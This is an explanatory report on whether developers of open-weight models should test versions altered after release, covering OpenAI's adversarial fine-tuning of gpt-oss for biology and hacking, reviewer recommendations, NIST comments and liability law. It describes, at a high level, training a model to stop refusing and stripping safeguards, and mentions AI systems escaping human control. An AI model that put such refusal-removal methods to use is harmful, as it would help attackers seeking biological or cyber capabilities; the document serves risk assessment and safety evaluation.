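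*CTIFoundry* (2026) reports figures from defensive cyber work, in which a model analyses reports about threats. Researchers tested GPT-5.4 with specialised search tools, with written procedures for each kind of task, with both, and with neither. When it lacked the search tools, the model had an ordinary command line.

| Tasks | Neither | Tools only | Procedures only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
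| Average of all nine tasks | 0.610 | 0.746 | 0.672 | 0.829 |
| Task with the largest combined gain | 0.317 | 0.600 | 0.350 | 1.000 |
| Task where both did worse than tools alone | 0.660 | 0.787 | 0.660 | 0.723 |

On average, the combined gain from the two additions was 0.219, close to the sum of their separate gains, 0.198. On the task in the middle row, however, the combined gain was 0.683, more than twice the sum of the separate gains. Without the written procedure, the model sometimes searched directly for an answer and accepted one that looked plausible but was wrong. On the task in the last row, adding the procedure to the tools made the result worse.

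Tools, vision and longer context are likely to have similar effects when combined. Each web page or program result that a tool returns takes up space in the context window, so a longer window can make a search tool more useful. Vision lets a model operate programs that require seeing the screen. A search tool might also supply knowledge that the developer removed from the training data, as the sources did in O'Brien's experiment. People already combine retrofits, as the Nvidia forum user did by running GLM-5.2 with added vision inside a coding agent.

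Additions can also overlap. If a model can already run Python from a command line, a separate Python tool may add little. Davidson and colleagues describe a coding system whose developers added six techniques one after another. The share of problems solved rose from 6.7% to 12.2% overall, but three of the six steps slightly lowered it. The order affects how much each technique appears to contribute, because each is measured only by what it adds to the earlier ones.

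### From test scores to real laboratories

Even a large, well-measured gain on a test may not help anyone cause harm. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested this directly with 153 novices in a laboratory. Some had help from mid-2025 language models, and the others had only the internet. Among those with a model, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without.

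If the groups were about equal in size, that means roughly four people succeeded in one and five in the other. These numbers are too small to rule out a moderate benefit or harm. But most novices clearly still couldn't do the work with the models' help, even though leading models were by then outscoring experts on written biology tests.

Hong and colleagues give two reasons why test scores might not carry over. Laboratory work takes hands-on skill that a written question can't measure, and novices may not know how to get expert help from a model. Vision might help with the second problem, since a novice could show the model a failed experiment instead of describing it. It would help less if the novice can't handle the equipment properly. The trial compared people with and without a model, so it can't show whether adding vision or tools to that model would have changed the result.

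Test results are probably a better guide to real harm for cyberattacks, because the model can carry out the steps itself and often gets immediate feedback on whether they worked. But a practice challenge usually has no defenders to notice the attack and respond.

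## What did OpenAI find when it tested altered versions of gpt-oss?

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, it trained copies of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking. The copies improved substantially in biology but barely at all in hacking, and OpenAI concluded that neither reached its "High" threshold. OpenAI did not add vision or extend the context window, so the results mostly concern refusals, web browsing and further training.

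Wallace and colleagues published the study on 5 August 2025, the same day as the gpt-oss model card. They wrote that the results had contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. In the version for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, they wrote instead that the results led them to believe the net new harm from the release was limited.

### How OpenAI altered the model

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, good reinforcement learning software, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. This attacker could do a lot of further training on gpt-oss but couldn't build an equally capable model from scratch. To simulate the attacker, the team used the system OpenAI uses to train its own reasoning models. Few real attackers have anything as good, so the test was demanding in this respect.

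OpenAI first trained the model to stop refusing, by rewarding answers that complied with unsafe requests. For biology, it combined this training with web browsing practice and specialist biology data. The data included exercises in finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, because early experiments had shown that the model trailed human experts most at this task. For hacking, OpenAI trained a separate version on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, with a browser and a command line that had standard security tools installed. It described these methods only in general terms and didn't release the altered models.

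OpenAI mainly compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, one of its hosted models, which it had already judged to be below High. If the altered gpt-oss did no better than o3, it was below High too by OpenAI's standard. OpenAI also compared it with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, to see how much the release would add to what people could already download.

### Biology

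OpenAI used four biology tests of its own. The expert scores below come from Wallace and colleagues and from OpenAI's model card.

| Test | What the model must do | Expert score | Altered gpt-oss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long-form threat questions | Give accurate long answers about creating biological threats | About 20% | Above the experts, below o3 |
| Tacit knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions that depend on hands-on experience or specialist contacts | 80%, using the experts' most common answers | Below the experts, one point above o3 |
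| ProtocolQA | Find and fix errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | Below the experts and o3 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Find errors in protocols that are not available online | 36.4%, for an expert at the 80th percentile | Below the experts and o3 |

Results changed most on the long-form questions because the released model had refused to answer them. It refused often on only this test, so removing refusals can't explain much of the improvement on the others, which must have come mainly from browsing and the biology training. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the overall improvement in biology to removing refusals and to the browser.

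The altered gpt-oss was generally the most capable of the open models, though often by very little. It was about level with Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge, slightly better than DeepSeek R1 on ProtocolQA, and within the margin of error of all three other models on the long-form questions. But on TroubleshootingBench, both the altered and the original gpt-oss did significantly better than the other open models.

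That exception deserves some weight because OpenAI built TroubleshootingBench from protocols that scientists had used themselves and that nobody could look up, so no model could have memorised the answers. But the benchmark is small, with 52 questions in the version Wallace and colleagues used, and all the models scored below the 80th-percentile expert. The result weakens the claim that gpt-oss added nothing, though it does not show that gpt-oss added anything dangerous.

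SecureBio ran four further tests. On average, the altered gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 percentage points above DeepSeek R1 with browsing. That lead could be partly chance, since one test had 101 questions and another had 70. A score of 50% on 101 questions has a standard error of about five percentage points.

SecureBio also tried the model on longer design tasks and questioned it by hand. According to OpenAI's summary, SecureBio found it generally better than DeepSeek R1 but with less reliability and depth than o3. The comparison with R1 was less certain because of the software that gave R1 its browser. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for SecureBio to include, so OpenAI made that comparison itself and found them competitive with the altered gpt-oss.

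Two other results suggest that some easy ways of improving the model don't work. Taking the most common answer from several copies of the model didn't raise its score on tacit knowledge. OpenAI had also cut several sets of biology text in gpt-oss's original training data by about half, but this had no visible effect on its biology scores compared with those of o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model trained without that cut. Wallace and colleagues take this as a sign that an attacker might not gain much by training gpt-oss on more biology text. However, they didn't try this, and they list the omission among the reasons they may have underestimated the model.

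### Hacking

The hardest capture-the-flag challenges in the study were professional ones, which OpenAI kept out of the training data. OpenAI counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded in any of 12 attempts. The altered gpt-oss solved slightly more of these challenges than the original, but the difference was within the error bars. The altered model scored three percentage points lower than o3.

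OpenAI also tested models on five practice networks, called cyber ranges, where a model must chain several steps together to reach a goal. Every model, including o3, scored 0% without hints. OpenAI's accounts of the results with hints differ. Wallace and colleagues imply that models had some success, while OpenAI states in the model card that no model solved any scenario. Wallace's team tested a near-final version of gpt-oss and the model card covers the final one, but it isn't clear that this explains the difference.

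The team also trained gpt-oss on successful attempts by a stronger OpenAI model, and tried having it propose several next steps and choose the best. Neither method improved the score by more than four percentage points. Wei and colleagues had far more success with a different open model, but part of their gain came from allowing more attempts, whereas OpenAI's starting score was already based on 12 attempts. Wei and colleagues also used easier challenges, and gpt-oss already had extensive training in working with tools.

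### Why the training helped in biology but not in hacking

The two changes that helped most in biology, training the model not to refuse and giving it a browser, made little or no difference in the hacking tests. The original gpt-oss already never refused a hacking challenge. Even after training with the browser, the model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing turned up information that helped it make progress only 4% of the time.

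This makes sense given what the tests require. A biology question may depend on an obscure published fact that a browser can find. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model usually has to examine a particular system and work out how to break into it. The answer is unlikely to be online unless someone has posted it, and OpenAI blocked sites with solutions.

Most of the model's failures in hacking were general ones, such as wasting time on slow commands, making mistakes with its tools, ignoring useful hints and giving up on promising approaches too early. Wallace and colleagues weren't surprised that further hacking practice didn't fix these problems, because gpt-oss had already been trained extensively on long tasks.

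A better scaffold, the software around the model, might have helped more. A scaffold can stop a command that runs too long, keep a record of what the model has tried, or give parts of the task to other copies of the model. The team used fairly basic scaffolds and cites earlier studies in which more elaborate ones improved results. The small gain in hacking is therefore good evidence about further training but much weaker evidence about what outsiders could do by changing the scaffold.

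### What the study shows about retrofits

| Change | Did gpt-oss ship with it? | What OpenAI tried | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No refusals | No | Further training | Large gain on questions the released model refused |
| Web browsing | Yes | More training in using the browser | An important part of the biology gain; little help in hacking |
| More elaborate scaffolds | No | Choosing the best of several next steps in hacking tests | Minor gain; more complex designs untested |
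| Vision | No | Nothing reported | Unknown |
| Context beyond 131,072 tokens | No | Nothing reported | Unknown |

Browsing is the closest the study comes to testing what happens when someone adds a new ability to a model, but OpenAI was improving an ability that gpt-oss already had. Adding a browser to a model that has never had one might have a larger effect, because the model would gain access to information it lacked completely, or a smaller one, because a model not trained to browse could use the tool badly. The study doesn't show which is more likely, but it does give developers a good reason to include a browser when they test a model's biology capabilities.

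OpenAI blocked the browser from visiting sites that might contain the test answers, including a public collection of laboratory protocols for ProtocolQA. Without the block, a high score might show only that the model had looked up the answers. But an attacker could visit those sites, so the restricted browser may be somewhat less useful than an attacker's.

Vision is the most obvious omission. Wallace and colleagues state that every model took only the 101 text-only virology questions. OpenAI's model card is less clear. Its main text describes 350 questions in a "multimodal setting", meaning with images as well as text, but its appendix says that OpenAI ran text-only versions and used the final set of 322 questions. If the 101 questions came from that set, the test left out 221, or 69%.

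In the model card, OpenAI also treats the lack of vision as a limit on the danger, saying that the model's "text-only architecture inherently limits applicability" in laboratory work that depends on seeing things. This was true of gpt-oss as shipped, but "inherently" was too strong, because InternVL released a vision version of the smaller gpt-oss within three weeks. A developer that counts the lack of vision in a model's favour should at least estimate how the model would do with vision, or explain why nobody is likely to add it.

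The testing has a similar gap for longer context, though it probably matters less. OpenAI had already used YaRN to extend gpt-oss's context window to 131,072 tokens, and neither document reports a dangerous capability test with a longer one. Most of the biology questions would fit easily into the existing window. The cyber ranges take many steps, so a longer window could help there, but the general mistakes Wallace and colleagues describe don't seem to come from too short a window.

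OpenAI did not fine-tune the three rival open models, and it gave them no browser in its own biology tests, although it looked at Perplexity Deep Research as a rough guide to what R1 might do with one. Giving rivals less help is a fairly safe error when judging marginal risk. If Kimi K2 nearly matches gpt-oss without extra training, it would probably come closer still with the same training, and gpt-oss would add even less to what was available. But the tests don't show whether browsing and further training help some models more than others.

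### What outside reviewers made of it

OpenAI asked SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, an organisation that tests AI models, to review its method. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as most urgent. It added training data on finding errors in protocols, updated the virology test and created TroubleshootingBench as a check on ProtocolQA.

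One urgent recommendation that OpenAI turned down was to let the model generate several answers in every test and pick the best. OpenAI had done this in some tests and expected little gain from doing it in the rest. The results in hacking and on tacit knowledge make that plausible, but the other tests measured gpt-oss with less help than an attacker could easily give it.

METR (2025) made 17 of the 22 recommendations. Its review was not meant to judge whether OpenAI should release the weights or to assess the model as a whole. The first results METR saw came from a maliciously fine-tuned o4-mini, because OpenAI had not yet run the experiments on gpt-oss. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to differences between the draft and the published study, but it says its conclusions stayed the same.

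The review's rules may have made it hard to propose tests of retrofits, because OpenAI would consider only suggestions it could carry out in 14 business days. Building a vision version and testing it properly might have taken longer. None of METR's six most urgent recommendations concerned vision or longer context.

The study also did not cover later changes by better-funded groups. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and publishes the new weights, which other people then develop further. Umans-ai has already done something similar on a smaller scale by adding vision to DeepSeek V4 Flash. An attacker with a small budget could start with a model that someone else has spent much more to improve.

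METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI hasn't published the scores at which a model would count as High. OpenAI told METR that it had set these thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but did not share them or its reasoning for them. It said the final decision is holistic and also considers possible threats and available safeguards. Outsiders can therefore check that the altered gpt-oss mostly scored below o3, but not how far either model was from the High threshold.

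The missing thresholds matter more because the decision may have depended heavily on one or two tests. When METR began its review, o3 was already above the experts on three of OpenAI's four biology tests. The exception was ProtocolQA, which uses only text. If OpenAI had added vision to gpt-oss, its ProtocolQA score would probably have stayed the same, even if the model had become much more useful to someone in a laboratory. A developer testing a model with added vision therefore needs tests in which what the model sees can change its answer.

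Clear cases of other developers repeating OpenAI's full procedure are hard to find. The closest parallel involves models that process DNA and protein sequences. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* describes BioRiskEval, a set of tests for such models that researchers at Princeton, SecureBio and other organisations developed. The researchers found that harmful knowledge could remain in a model after its developer had filtered the training data, and that common techniques, including further training, could recover it. BioRiskEval differs from OpenAI's method but reflects the same view that testing an open model only as released isn't enough.

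### Small steps can add up

The case for releasing gpt-oss rested partly on the claim that similar open models already existed. Wallace and colleagues warn that this argument can fail if developers use it repeatedly. Suppose that a score of 50 on some test is dangerous, the best open model scores 30, and every developer is willing to release a model that scores up to three points higher than the best one available. The seventh release could then score 51, even though no developer had taken a large step.

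OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, but Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out while it was still working on the model. OpenAI concluded from these newer models that gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology. The marginal risk of releasing gpt-oss had fallen within weeks, although the model itself was no safer. Once released, gpt-oss became one of the models that the next developer could cite to argue that its own release would add little risk.

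OpenAI also applied an absolute standard when it compared the altered model with o3 and with its own High threshold. That standard will be harder for new models to meet. SecureBio found in April 2026 that pre-release versions of GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, beat every human expert score on its question-based biology tests. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace. They called for ways to stop people from training models for dangerous tasks, and for more investment in defences against biological threats and cyberattacks.

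Retrofits can also raise the absolute risk without changing the marginal risk. Suppose an older open model scores 42 and a newer one scores 44 on the same invented test, where 50 is dangerous. If vision adds ten points to each, they score 52 and 54. The newer model still scores only two points higher, but both are now above the limit. A developer that compared only the text versions, or looked only at the difference between the models, would miss that both had crossed it.

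## What speaks for and against testing more than the released version?

Most people in this debate accept that developers should test a capable open model before release. They disagree about how far the tests should go beyond the released version, and about who should run and pay for them. The case for testing some altered versions is strong, but most people who make it are thinking of fine-tuning, so it doesn't automatically extend to vision or a longer context window.

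Many of the objections come from public comments on NIST AI 800-1, the US AI Safety Institute's draft guide to misuse risk. The institute, part of the standards agency NIST, published the first draft in July 2024 and took comments until 9 September.

### A release can't be undone, but a release plan can change

Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, as Tse and colleagues, Casper and colleagues and the UK AI Security Institute stress. Waiting delays the release, but releasing too early may put a dangerous model permanently out of the developer's control. So if a later addition could make the model dangerous, and a test could show this in advance, the developer should run the test before release.

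This argument works only if a bad result would change what the developer does. Roughly,

value of the test = p × d × H − (1 − p) × f × B − c

Here p is the chance that some alteration makes the model dangerous, d is the chance that the test detects the danger, and H is the net harm that withholding the model would avoid. A safe model fails the test with probability f, and B is the benefit lost if the developer then withholds it. The test costs c.

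Suppose, using invented numbers, that p is 2%, d is 50% and H is $10 billion. The test then avoids an expected $100 million of harm. If f is 5% and B is $1 billion, false alarms cost an expected $49 million, so the test is worth running if it costs less than $51 million. If f is 15%, false alarms cost an expected $147 million, which is more than the harm the test avoids. Most of the arguments below are about the size of one of these quantities.

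A model that tests badly could still be released in some form. Tse and colleagues propose full release only if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable for both the model and its likely modifications, such as versions with refusals removed. For riskier models, they suggest staged or restricted access. They would suspend release if a model crosses a "red line", meaning an unacceptable outcome. A companion framework by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI specifies these red lines for fields such as biological threats and cyberattacks.

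A test just before release may reveal a problem too late for one of the most promising remedies. Tse and colleagues and the UK AI Security Institute both rate filtering the training data among the most promising safeguards, but developers have to do it before training. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer may discover faulty filtering only at the end of a long training run, and may then have to start again. The expense of retraining gives the developer a strong reason to explain away the test result.

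Another reply is that irreversible releases have gone fairly well so far. Ball (2024), in *Comment on NIST/AISI AI 800-1*, wrote that powerful open models had been available for as long as the US institute had existed, without causing a major security incident. Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, was giving his own views. His point is a fair reason to doubt that earlier open models were very dangerous, but it is much weaker evidence about models like Beam and GLM-5.2, which have since beaten human experts on written virology questions.

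### Attackers can choose which version they use

Any harm will come from the version that an attacker uses. Attackers can alter an open model, and they have reason to whenever that makes it more useful to them. A developer that tests only the released version may therefore not be testing the one that attackers will use.

This is the main reason Casper and colleagues call tests of altered models necessary. Besides fine-tuning, they list changes such as deleting parts of the network, merging it with another model and storing its weights at lower precision. They also warn that testing only the released version rewards superficial safeguards. A developer can get a reassuring score by training the model to refuse, even if outsiders can remove the refusals in minutes.

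The UK AI Security Institute makes a similar case for full-access audits, in which auditors get the weights and can modify the model themselves. It considers these audits and training-data filtering the two most important techniques for managing open models.

Neither group discusses adding vision or lengthening the context window. Casper and colleagues do ask how well a model that lacks dangerous knowledge would do with a search tool, compared with a model that already has the knowledge. They know of no direct test of this on large models.

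The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, and Data & Society, a research institute, come closer to asking for tests with features that others may add. Their joint comment on the first NIST draft discusses red teams, the people a developer asks to attack a model to find weaknesses. If the developer expects people to commonly use the model with a scaffold that lets it act in many steps, the two groups want the red team to have that scaffold too. The same reasoning would cover vision if the developer expects outsiders to add it, though CDT and Data & Society don't go that far.

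One argument against broader testing is that few attackers can alter a very large model. Tse and colleagues divide potential attackers into ordinary users, skilled developers with one machine, professional teams, and groups with resources like the model developer's. They think the risk from the largest models comes mainly from well-resourced attackers, because these models take so much computing power to run and fine-tune. But they add that a professional team can publish an altered version for everyone else to download. The vision versions of GLM-5.2 spread this way, so the difficulty of altering a model protects people only until someone shares an altered version.

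The argument shows that testing the released version isn't enough, but testing an altered version may not be enough either. A developer that tests the wrong alteration, or makes the right one badly, is still measuring a system that no attacker would use.

### The developer has the best means of testing

Before release, only the developer and the people it invites have the weights. The developer knows the training data and already has the hardware and software to train the model further. If somebody has to test altered versions in advance, the developer is the obvious choice. The first NIST draft concentrated on the original developers for a similar reason, on the grounds that they contribute most to a model's capabilities, safeguards and availability.

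The AI Alliance, a group of companies, universities and non-profits that promotes open AI, quoted that passage and objected that later developers know more about how people will use the model. For example, summarising a restaurant's lunch options carries a different risk from summarising potential terrorist threats, although the technical task is the same. This is a good point about ordinary products, but it matters less for dangerous capability assessments, which test whether the model can do a harmful task at all.

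A more serious problem is that developers have an interest in the result. CDT and Data & Society warned in their joint comment that a developer's own staff may face pressure to read an ambiguous result as a sign of low risk. Commenting alone on the second NIST draft, CDT (2025) later said developers should give independent evaluators access before deployment.

Tests of retrofitted models are likely to produce ambiguous results, because a low score may mean only that the developer did a poor job of adding vision. An independent team would be better able to judge whether that had happened, if the developer gave it enough time and access.

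### What the NIST commenters asked for

Commenters who favoured open models mainly objected that the first draft assumed the developer would keep control of the model. Ball counted 14 example safeguards in the draft, nine of them incompatible with open release. Another seemed to him to advise against open release altogether. Open developers could use the remaining four because they applied only to training before deployment.

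Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, judged three of the draft's seven objectives to be fundamentally at odds with open development: preventing theft of the model, managing misuse risk before deployment, and responding to misuse afterwards. SIIA (2024), a trade association for software and information companies, thought the objective of not widening access until the developer had managed the risks would be extremely difficult for any developer to meet, and perhaps impossible for an open one.

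| Commenter | Main requests | What it wrote about later changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mozilla | Split duties by role, and scale them to a project's size or impact | Users add components that the original developer can't see |
| AI Alliance | Give each duty to whoever can best reduce the risk | Developers can't control how others modify a model |
| SIIA | Cover everyone who builds or uses AI, and ask only for what is technically feasible | How open a model is affects how well its developer can foresee misuse |
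| Ball | Write specific guidance for open developers | Developers need ways to stop fine-tuning from removing safeguards |
| CDT and Data & Society | Put subject experts in red teams, and explain how developers weigh benefits against risks | Fine-tuning can undo safeguards, even by accident |

None of these five comments opposes testing before release as such. The AI Alliance wrote that open developers "can and should" identify the most significant misuse risks, and it wanted NIST to recommend red-teaming before release. Mozilla asked NIST to promote red-teaming by the open-source community. Ball's request for safeguards that survive fine-tuning implies some testing of altered versions, because a developer has to fine-tune a model to find out whether its safeguards hold.

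None of the five discusses testing a text-only model with vision added, although Mozilla notes that people increasingly run several models together, including some that handle more than text. The Center for Data Innovation also asked for guidelines tailored to open and closed models in its *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024).

The second draft came out in January 2025. NIST said it had added material for others who build on or distribute models, while keeping developers as the main audience. CDT welcomed the change, and the AI Alliance said NIST had adopted many of its recommendations.

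### Nobody can test every change

The number of possible configurations grows exponentially with the number of retrofits. If outsiders could add any combination of ten retrofits, a developer would have 1,024 configurations to test. If each retrofit came in three versions, there would be more than a million. No developer can test them all, so critics can argue that a duty to test altered models has no natural limit.

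Choosing which modifications to test is hard even for fine-tuning alone. Casper and colleagues note that a standard fine-tuning attack can vary in its data, training method, number of steps and step size. Researchers don't yet know which of these variations testers need to try and which are redundant. Mozilla raised a similar difficulty about combined systems, asking whether four models of four billion parameters each, running together, would fall under the NIST guide.

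A developer that can't test every change can still test the few that seem most likely or most powerful. Crash tests are useful even though they can't reproduce every road accident. Choosing which changes to test is hard, but Casper and colleagues treat that as a problem for further research rather than a reason to stop testing.

The objection is stronger against claims that a model is safe, because passing tests in five configurations doesn't show that a sixth is harmless. SIIA also worried that people would take "managing" risk to mean reducing the possibility of harm to zero, which no set of tests could show. A workable rule would have to specify how much testing is enough.

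### Whoever adds a capability should be responsible for it

People who add vision or tools to a model choose to do so, know what they want the system for, and can test the result. The original developer may never hear of it. For this reason, Mozilla, the AI Alliance and SIIA all want the guidance to share out responsibility. Mozilla points out that open models often pass between many parties, with new goals and licences, and that the original developer usually has no legal liability for what happens later.

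This rule is reasonable for a company like Baseten, which could test its vision version of GLM-5.2 before publishing it. It doesn't help with people who intend harm, because they won't run safety tests. A well-meaning hobbyist may have no access to virology tests or to experts who can interpret them. Even if one developer tests a modified model and decides not to publish it, someone else can make the same modification.

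A developer may have a reason to test more than the released version even if it would not be at fault for later harm. A person who adds a dangerous ability to a model may deserve most of the blame, but the original developer may still have had the best chance to prevent the harm.

CDT and Data & Society suggest that developers share the work of testing with those who modify their models. Developers would warn them that modifications can weaken safeguards, and would point them to suitable tests or provide the tests. The two groups cite Meta and Google, which have released safety tools and guides along with their open models. Such warnings and tests would help careful modifiers, but they would not address the problem of attackers.

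### Attackers may already have something as good

If attackers can get the same ability from existing models, withholding a new one prevents little harm. H in the formula would then be small, and an expensive test wouldn't be worth running. For this reason, Mozilla wanted NIST to define misuse risk as marginal risk, and the AI Alliance and SIIA also favoured a marginal standard. They cited a July 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, another US agency. TechFreedom (2024), a technology policy group, quotes the report as finding too little evidence to settle whether restrictions on open models were justified.

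A developer can't rely on marginal risk until someone has measured it, and Tse and colleagues write that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with what is already available. Since outsiders can retrofit older models too, the argument from marginal risk can even be a reason for more testing.

The answer also depends on whether attackers can already use the same abilities in hosted models. A hosted model may have a dangerous ability but refuse to use it for attackers, and its developer can close their accounts. An equally capable open model adds a lot of risk if those safeguards work, but much less if attackers can easily get around them.

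Tse and colleagues apply marginal risk by recommending the most intensive tests for open models that surpass the best hosted ones, standard tests for those that match them, and simpler tests for those well behind. This saves effort where the danger is probably low, but the developer would still need some evidence that additions such as tools or vision wouldn't close the gap.

### Building the worst version may be dangerous in itself

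A developer may have to build an altered model to find out how dangerous it could be. Someone could steal that model, and publishing the method could help others repeat the work. The developer shouldn't run the test if either risk outweighs the value of what it would learn.

Wallace and colleagues considered the danger of publishing their method for gpt-oss, but judged that the benefits of openness outweighed it because they gave only high-level details. In its first draft, NIST asked developers to disclose information about misuse risks, and SIIA feared that these disclosures could become a "roadmap for malicious behavior". That concern is about publishing the information, so it isn't an argument against private tests.

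Theft is a concern for test versions. Mozilla and Ball were right that it makes little sense to guard weights that a developer is about to publish, but the developer doesn't intend to publish a maliciously fine-tuned test copy. The developer needs to protect that copy, and probably delete it after the tests.

How much danger the test adds depends on the change. Connecting a browser or adding general vision teaches the model nothing specifically harmful, and outsiders may well do the same after release, but training on specialist biology data could create a model that few outsiders could build. This objection therefore justifies caution about malicious fine-tuning more than about most retrofits.

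### Small developers may not be able to afford it

Much of the cost of a test doesn't depend on the size of the developer. If a set of tests cost $500,000 (an invented figure), it would add 0.5% to the cost of a $100 million project and 50% to the cost of a $1 million one. A rule requiring the tests could therefore push small developers out and leave the market to the largest firms.

Mozilla argued that NIST's first draft would put a disproportionate burden on all but a handful of very large companies. The AI Alliance also worried about compliance costs, but those caused by conflicting rules in different places, not by tests of altered models.

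Mozilla's solution was to scale the requirements to a project's size or impact, though it admitted that this might add risk. Tse and colleagues instead limit their framework to open models that approach or match the frontier in risky fields, whoever makes them.

It seems safer to base testing requirements on a model's capabilities than on its developer's size. A small team can fine-tune a large model that somebody else trained, and the result may be as dangerous as anything from a big company. But the team might be unable to pay for the tests, so a rule based on capability would work better if small developers could share the costs or get outside help.

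### Pessimistic tests may block useful releases

Worst-case tests assume a capable attacker who uses the model effectively. Some models that would do more good than harm may fail such tests. If developers then withhold these models, researchers and defenders lose the benefits.

Open models have substantial benefits. Tse and colleagues note that defenders can run open models on their own computers to look for software vulnerabilities and respond to attacks. Ball points out that NIST released the first draft on the same day as a tool for evaluating models that works only on open ones. CDT and Data & Society think a model's benefits can outweigh risks that its developer can't manage, particularly for open models.

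The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt takes this argument unusually far in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025). He estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that releasing open models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause about 100,000 expected deaths a year, mostly through a small increase in the chance of a pandemic. He still thinks the releases would probably do more good than harm, because open models help outside researchers work on preventing much more powerful AI systems from escaping human control.

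His other estimates show why. He expects AI takeover and other causes to kill perhaps 20% of people, or about 1.6 billion of the world's eight billion. Open models would offset a year of the deaths he attributes to them if they reduced that toll by only about one part in 16,000. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on his estimate of the larger risk and on whether open models reduce it at all. He acknowledges that the reduction is uncertain and doesn't campaign for such releases.

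Even so, Greenblatt considers it unacceptable for companies not to evaluate their models effectively for this risk. A developer can test a model under pessimistic assumptions, get a bad result and still decide to release it. The test does harm only if the developer or a regulator treats the result as final without considering how likely the worst case is or the model's benefits.

Developers can also be too pessimistic by counting the same danger twice. Tse and colleagues want stricter capability thresholds for open models as released, partly because outsiders can improve the models. If a developer tests a model with those improvements and also applies the stricter threshold, it may reject a model that is reasonably safe. A smaller safety margin would make more sense when the developer has tested the model with strong alterations.

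CDT and Data & Society also warn that developers who are allowed to weigh benefits against risks may exaggerate the benefits, so the two groups want developers to document how they reach a decision.

### Which disagreements could evidence settle?

| Question | Evidence that would help | What would still need a judgment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How much do retrofits increase dangerous capabilities? | Tests of the same weights with and without each retrofit | How large an increase matters |
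| Could attackers get the same ability elsewhere? | Tests of existing models with the same additions | Whether many small increases in risk are acceptable |
| Would the tests drive out small developers? | Test costs and release decisions for developers of different sizes | Who should pay |
| How much do open weights help research and defence? | Work that people could do with open models but not with hosted ones | How much risk to the public those benefits justify |

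Better evidence would narrow these disagreements, but it wouldn't settle who should bear the risk. Someone killed in an AI-assisted attack may have had no say in the release and gained little from it. Greenblatt is sympathetic to open models, but thinks it would be "unilateral and aggressive" for a company to release one that might well be this dangerous. He makes an exception for releases approved by an impartial and legitimate body, such as a citizens' assembly. CDT and Data & Society similarly want developers to consult the people most exposed to each kind of harm.

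While the evidence is missing, the public bears most of the risk if developers may release a model until others show that it is dangerous. Requiring developers to show first that the model is safe when altered shifts the burden to them and to everyone who would have benefited from an earlier release. The US telecommunications agency took the first approach in 2024, when it advised the government not to restrict open weights for the time being and to keep watching for specific risks.

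## Which later changes count as foreseeable?

A later change is foreseeable if a developer could reasonably expect others to make it within a stated period after release. For a capable text-only model released in 2026, adding web search, a command line or vision would count under almost any sensible definition. Longer context, specialist tools and heavy further training are harder to classify. The idea of foreseeability comes from product liability law. Courts usually judge it after an injury, but a developer choosing tests has to judge it before anything has gone wrong.

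### Misused and altered products in US law

*When Is Misuse Reasonably Foreseeable?*, an article in *In Compliance Magazine*, describes how US manufacturers' liability widened. At first they were liable only for products that were unsafe for their intended use. By 1998 the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of US case law, covered all reasonably foreseeable uses, and its comments added foreseeable misuse, alteration and modification.

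Almost any accident looks foreseeable afterwards, so courts rely on the word "reasonably" to limit the rule, with inconsistent results. In cases collected by the legal scholar David Owen, courts found it foreseeable that people would disable a machine's safety devices, but disagreed about a youth who rocked a vending machine until it fell on him. Removing a model's refusals resembles disabling a safety device, so it is probably foreseeable. Adding vision is more like fitting a new part, and the old cases are less helpful there.

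New York law protects manufacturers more. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice Division of Package Machinery Co* (1980), the Court of Appeals held that a manufacturer isn't liable if someone substantially alters the product after sale and the alteration causes the injury. If the alteration disables a key safety feature, the manufacturer is protected "however foreseeable" the alteration was, according to a passage from *Robinson* that the Appellate Division quoted in *Smith v. Minster Machine Co* (1996).

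New York courts give this protection only to manufacturers whose product was safe to begin with. In *Hoover v New Holland N. Am., Inc*, the sellers of a post-hole digger relied on the defence because the owner had removed a worn-out safety shield, and they lost their appeal in the New York Court of Appeals. The same court held in *Liriano v. Hobart Corp* that a manufacturer may still have to warn people about the dangers of an altered product.

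Under the New York approach, a developer that expected outsiders to remove a model's refusals would still owe no more than a warning. That makes some sense for factory machines, where an injured worker can often identify who altered the machine. It works badly for models, because an attacker will ignore the warning and people may never find out who altered the model.

### What European law adds

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product. When courts judge whether a product is defective, they must consider its reasonably foreseeable use, any ability to acquire new features after sale, and the foreseeable effect of other products that people are likely to use with it. For an open-weight model, those other products could include a browser or an image encoder.

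The directive carries over only partly, for several reasons:

- Its preamble limits reasonably foreseeable use to what could result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour", which doesn't describe building a weapon. However, the maker of a defective product stays fully liable even if a third party, such as a hacker, helped to cause the damage.
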